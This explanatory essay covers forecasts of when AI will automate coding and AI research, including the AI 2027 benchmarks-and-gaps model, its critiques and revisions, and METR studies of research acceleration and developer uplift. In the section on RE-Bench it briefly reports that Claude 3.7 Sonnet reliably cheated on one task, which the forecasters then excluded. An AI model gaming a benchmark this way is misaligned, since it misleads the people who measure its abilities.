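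In reality the tasks are not independent, since one model attempts all of them and a better model helps with most. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research goes well over the two years, in which case each task has a 95% chance, and otherwise each has a 65% chance. The average for a single task is still 80%, but the chance for all ten rises to

$$0.5 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.65^{10} \approx 0.31 .$$

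With perfect correlation, the chance for the whole job would be 80%. However strong the correlation, the chance for the whole job is never higher than the chance for its hardest task. If nine tasks are nearly certain and one has a 20% chance, the job has at most a 20% chance.

The same reasoning applies to waiting times. If each unsolved task has a constant monthly chance of being solved, an 80% chance within two years means that half of such tasks are solved within about 10 months. For ten independent tasks, the median wait until all are solved is about 3.4 years, nearly four times as long.

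Employers don't have to wait for the last task before they use AI for the others. The benefit is limited by the work that remains. If AI makes a fraction f of a job's working time s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} .$$

Making half of a job ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

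Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, raise this concern about research, where faster progress on some tasks may add little if other essential ones remain bottlenecks. They analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists had to follow up on the model's output, for example to check or revise it.

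An employer might also change the job by dropping the slowest task, giving it to a specialist or redesigning the product so that the task is no longer needed. The ten-task calculation is about replacing a worker in an unchanged job, so its standard may be stricter than an employer's.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One of them, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with the date a benchmark is saturated and adds a delay for each way in which real work is harder than the benchmark. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineer at a leading company, and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

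They chose RE-Bench as the starting point because its tasks resemble the work of engineers at AI companies. They used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one that was too easy to solve by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They counted RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5, which they judged to be about what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

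An S-curve fitted to past scores reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. The authors thought this was slightly too fast and used ranges based on their own judgment. Jurkovic's 80% interval for the saturation date ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

Next, they listed the remaining gaps and described a milestone for crossing each one. The milestones get strictly harder, so an AI has to pass them in order. For example, the third milestone keeps the long tasks and large codebases of the first two but takes away the tests and leaves only a vague description of what the project should deliver. For each gap, they estimated how many months of progress it would take at the pace of 2024:

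| Gap between RE-Bench and the real job | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or other outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
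| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Finally, a simulation repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and adds the values, then shortens each total because AI speeds up AI research as it improves. It also subtracts a few weeks or months because companies have stronger models internally than they release.

Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, 44 months after publication. That period had to cover both the wait for saturation and about 42 months' worth of gaps, so the forecast relied heavily on the assumed speed-up.

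The FutureSearch forecasters used the same range as Lifland for the saturation date, but their median for the superhuman coder was 2032. Nearly all of the difference from his forecast must come from what happens after saturation. The largest disagreement, in months, was over how long it would take to close the gap in working without outside feedback. The FutureSearch forecasters expected 18.3 months and Jurkovic expected 3. Lifland's 80% interval for this gap ran from less than a month to nearly four years. Nobody could measure the gap in April 2025, because researchers find it hard to build benchmarks of work without clear feedback.

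### The criticism and the reply

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast in mid-2025. A main target was an assumption about time horizons, which affects the largest gap in Lifland's column and matters even more in the other model, which extrapolates time horizons directly. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their median estimate, then infinitely many doublings take

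$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months} .$$

If doubling times shrink as assumed, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon required in the extrapolation model was ten working years. Reaching that from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025 would take 73 months with a steady doubling time and 37 months with shrinking ones. If the models of early 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, the steady forecast would be 44 months longer, but the shrinking one would be only five months longer. The shrinking forecast therefore depends mostly on its assumptions and very little on what models could do in early 2025.

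The forecasters replied that the starting point and the assumption of accelerating growth are connected, so anyone who thought models were still at one second should also think acceleration less likely at that stage. They expected acceleration partly because the growth of time horizons had already sped up in 2024, and partly because people seem to find going from one-month to two-month tasks easier than going from one day to two. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, making acceleration less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. The revision also better accounted for research getting harder as it advances. Together, these changes moved Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

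In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in their code for how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up starts at 1.1 times and ends at 8.5 times, they had meant it to be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06. The error made the median forecast about nine months earlier. They added a disclaimer that the forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable.

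Another objection to any forecast of this kind is that people are bad at listing in advance what a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after models cross the old ones. The standard example is chess, which some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play well. One reply is that RE-Bench is much closer to the job in question than chess was. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover unforeseen gaps, but its estimates range from 3 to almost 15 months.

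### How the same forecasters see it in late 2026

The group behind *AI 2027* replaced both models at the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate when that would happen.

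Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data arrived. Despite the slower progress, their forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

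Some of that change came from new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Some came from how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to lower the required time horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be. They added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. The uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus one, so that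 no benefit counts as zero. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, that quantity is 0.5. After three doublings it would be 4, and engineers would work five times as fast.

This change avoids much of the difficulty with the gaps. Uplift is measured on real work, so it already includes the effects of unclear instructions, large codebases and slow feedback. But it is far harder to measure than a benchmark score.

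In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's study of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Thomas Kwa had used a simpler model, published in METR's notes in February, to forecast 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

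### A worked example

A forecaster can divide the time until a kind of work is automated into four stages. Developers first build a test with a grader, models then saturate it, further progress closes the gap between the test and real work, and finally employers adopt the system. The ranges are assumptions. The saturation range roughly follows recent benchmark lifetimes, and the gap range is wide because Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch disagreed so much about it. In the last column, the other three stages stay at their middle values.

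| Stage | Low (months) | Middle | High | Total as this stage varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the test | 2 | 4 | 8 | 56 to 62 |
| Saturating it | 6 | 12 | 24 | 52 to 70 |
| Closing the gap to real work | 6 | 24 | 96 | 40 to 130 |
| Adoption | 6 | 18 | 54 | 46 to 94 |

The middle values add up to 58 months, of which saturation accounts for 12. If models saturated the test on the day of its release, the total would be 46 months. Uncertainty about the gap changes the total by up to 90 months, five times as much as uncertainty about saturation. A better estimate of the gap would therefore improve this forecast much more than more precise data on benchmark lifetimes would.

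The stages can overlap, so adding up their lengths overestimates the total time. Companies adopt coding agents before the agents are reliable, and developers work on messy tasks while the tidy ones are still unsolved. The gap can also be close to zero. Passing the grader is the whole job when a mathematician wants a proof that a computer can check, and most of the job when someone needs a program to run faster. Without the gap, the total in the example falls to 34 months and adoption becomes the longest stage. The gap is large for the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, on which Hong found that no model met the employee standard.

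### Will the rate change?

All of these calculations assume a steady pace of progress. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether the pace at Anthropic had changed, with access to internal data and staff. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

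The underlying measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR warned that the estimate may be too high if Anthropic has tuned its models to these benchmarks, or because the company's earlier progress was comparatively slow.

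That second possibility seems to matter. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, so some of the 1.9 may be Anthropic catching up. The content of the index could also contribute. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end.

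Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People outside Anthropic can't check this because, according to METR, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

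METR is less certain about what is causing the current acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR had no decisive evidence. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

The index's most important limit for forecasting automation is that it measures verifiable tasks. In the worked example, progress 1.9 times as fast would shorten saturation from 12 months to about 6. If the gap to real work also closed 1.9 times as fast, the total would fall from 58 months to 41. If the speedup applied only to tasks with graders, the total would fall to 52. METR's measurement supports the smaller reduction, while the larger one needs separate evidence about open-ended work.

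### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI is speeding up AI research, the resulting improvements in AI could speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take to double the overall pace of progress, which comes from better methods and more computing for training. If AI improves only the methods, they have to advance more than twice as fast. For example, if methods used to account for half of progress, they have to contribute three times as much as before, because the contribution from computing hasn't changed.

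Researchers also need computing for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of new methods rises with the square root of labour:

$$\text{pace of new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing}} .$$

To make methods advance two to three times as fast, labour must then increase four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast. This matches informal polls at Anthropic, in which employees' estimates went as high as 12 times, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

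The tenfold figure depends on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, the first step would require a speed-up of 2.7 to 4.8 times instead of four to nine. Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain. Still, some acceleration of this kind exceeded forecasters' expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

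Experiments measure more directly how much AI helps, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a larger study that August but later decided that the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). More and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

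A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

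That is a large gain between two models released about four months apart. The comparison group also had AI, so the gain doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. For Fable 5 to make researchers ten times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 would already have to make them 5.6 times as fast. The task also has an ideal grader, because anyone can time a script, and the result may not apply to choosing what to research.

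Surveys give lower figures, though they cover a broader group of people and earlier models. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to suspect that even this estimate was too high, and noted that the answer depends on what people are asked to compare. For example, someone using AI may spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken two days. If the dashboard was never worth two days of work, the time saved is much greater than the value gained.

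The amount of code is a similarly poor measure. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued in METR's notes that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents make the researchers more than twice as productive, which is much less than eightfold.

### From code to finished software

Writing code is only one part of producing the finished software that users get, so the number of releases can rise much less than the amount of code.

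Suppose AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, and coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release. If the rest stays at its old pace, the formula for partial automation gives

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3 ,$$

so releases rise by only about 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing the product. Even AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%.

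Releases rise more if agents take on more of the other work. If reviewing and testing make up half of the remaining 64%, and agents make them 2.8 times as fast too, releases rise by about 78% without any further improvement in coding.
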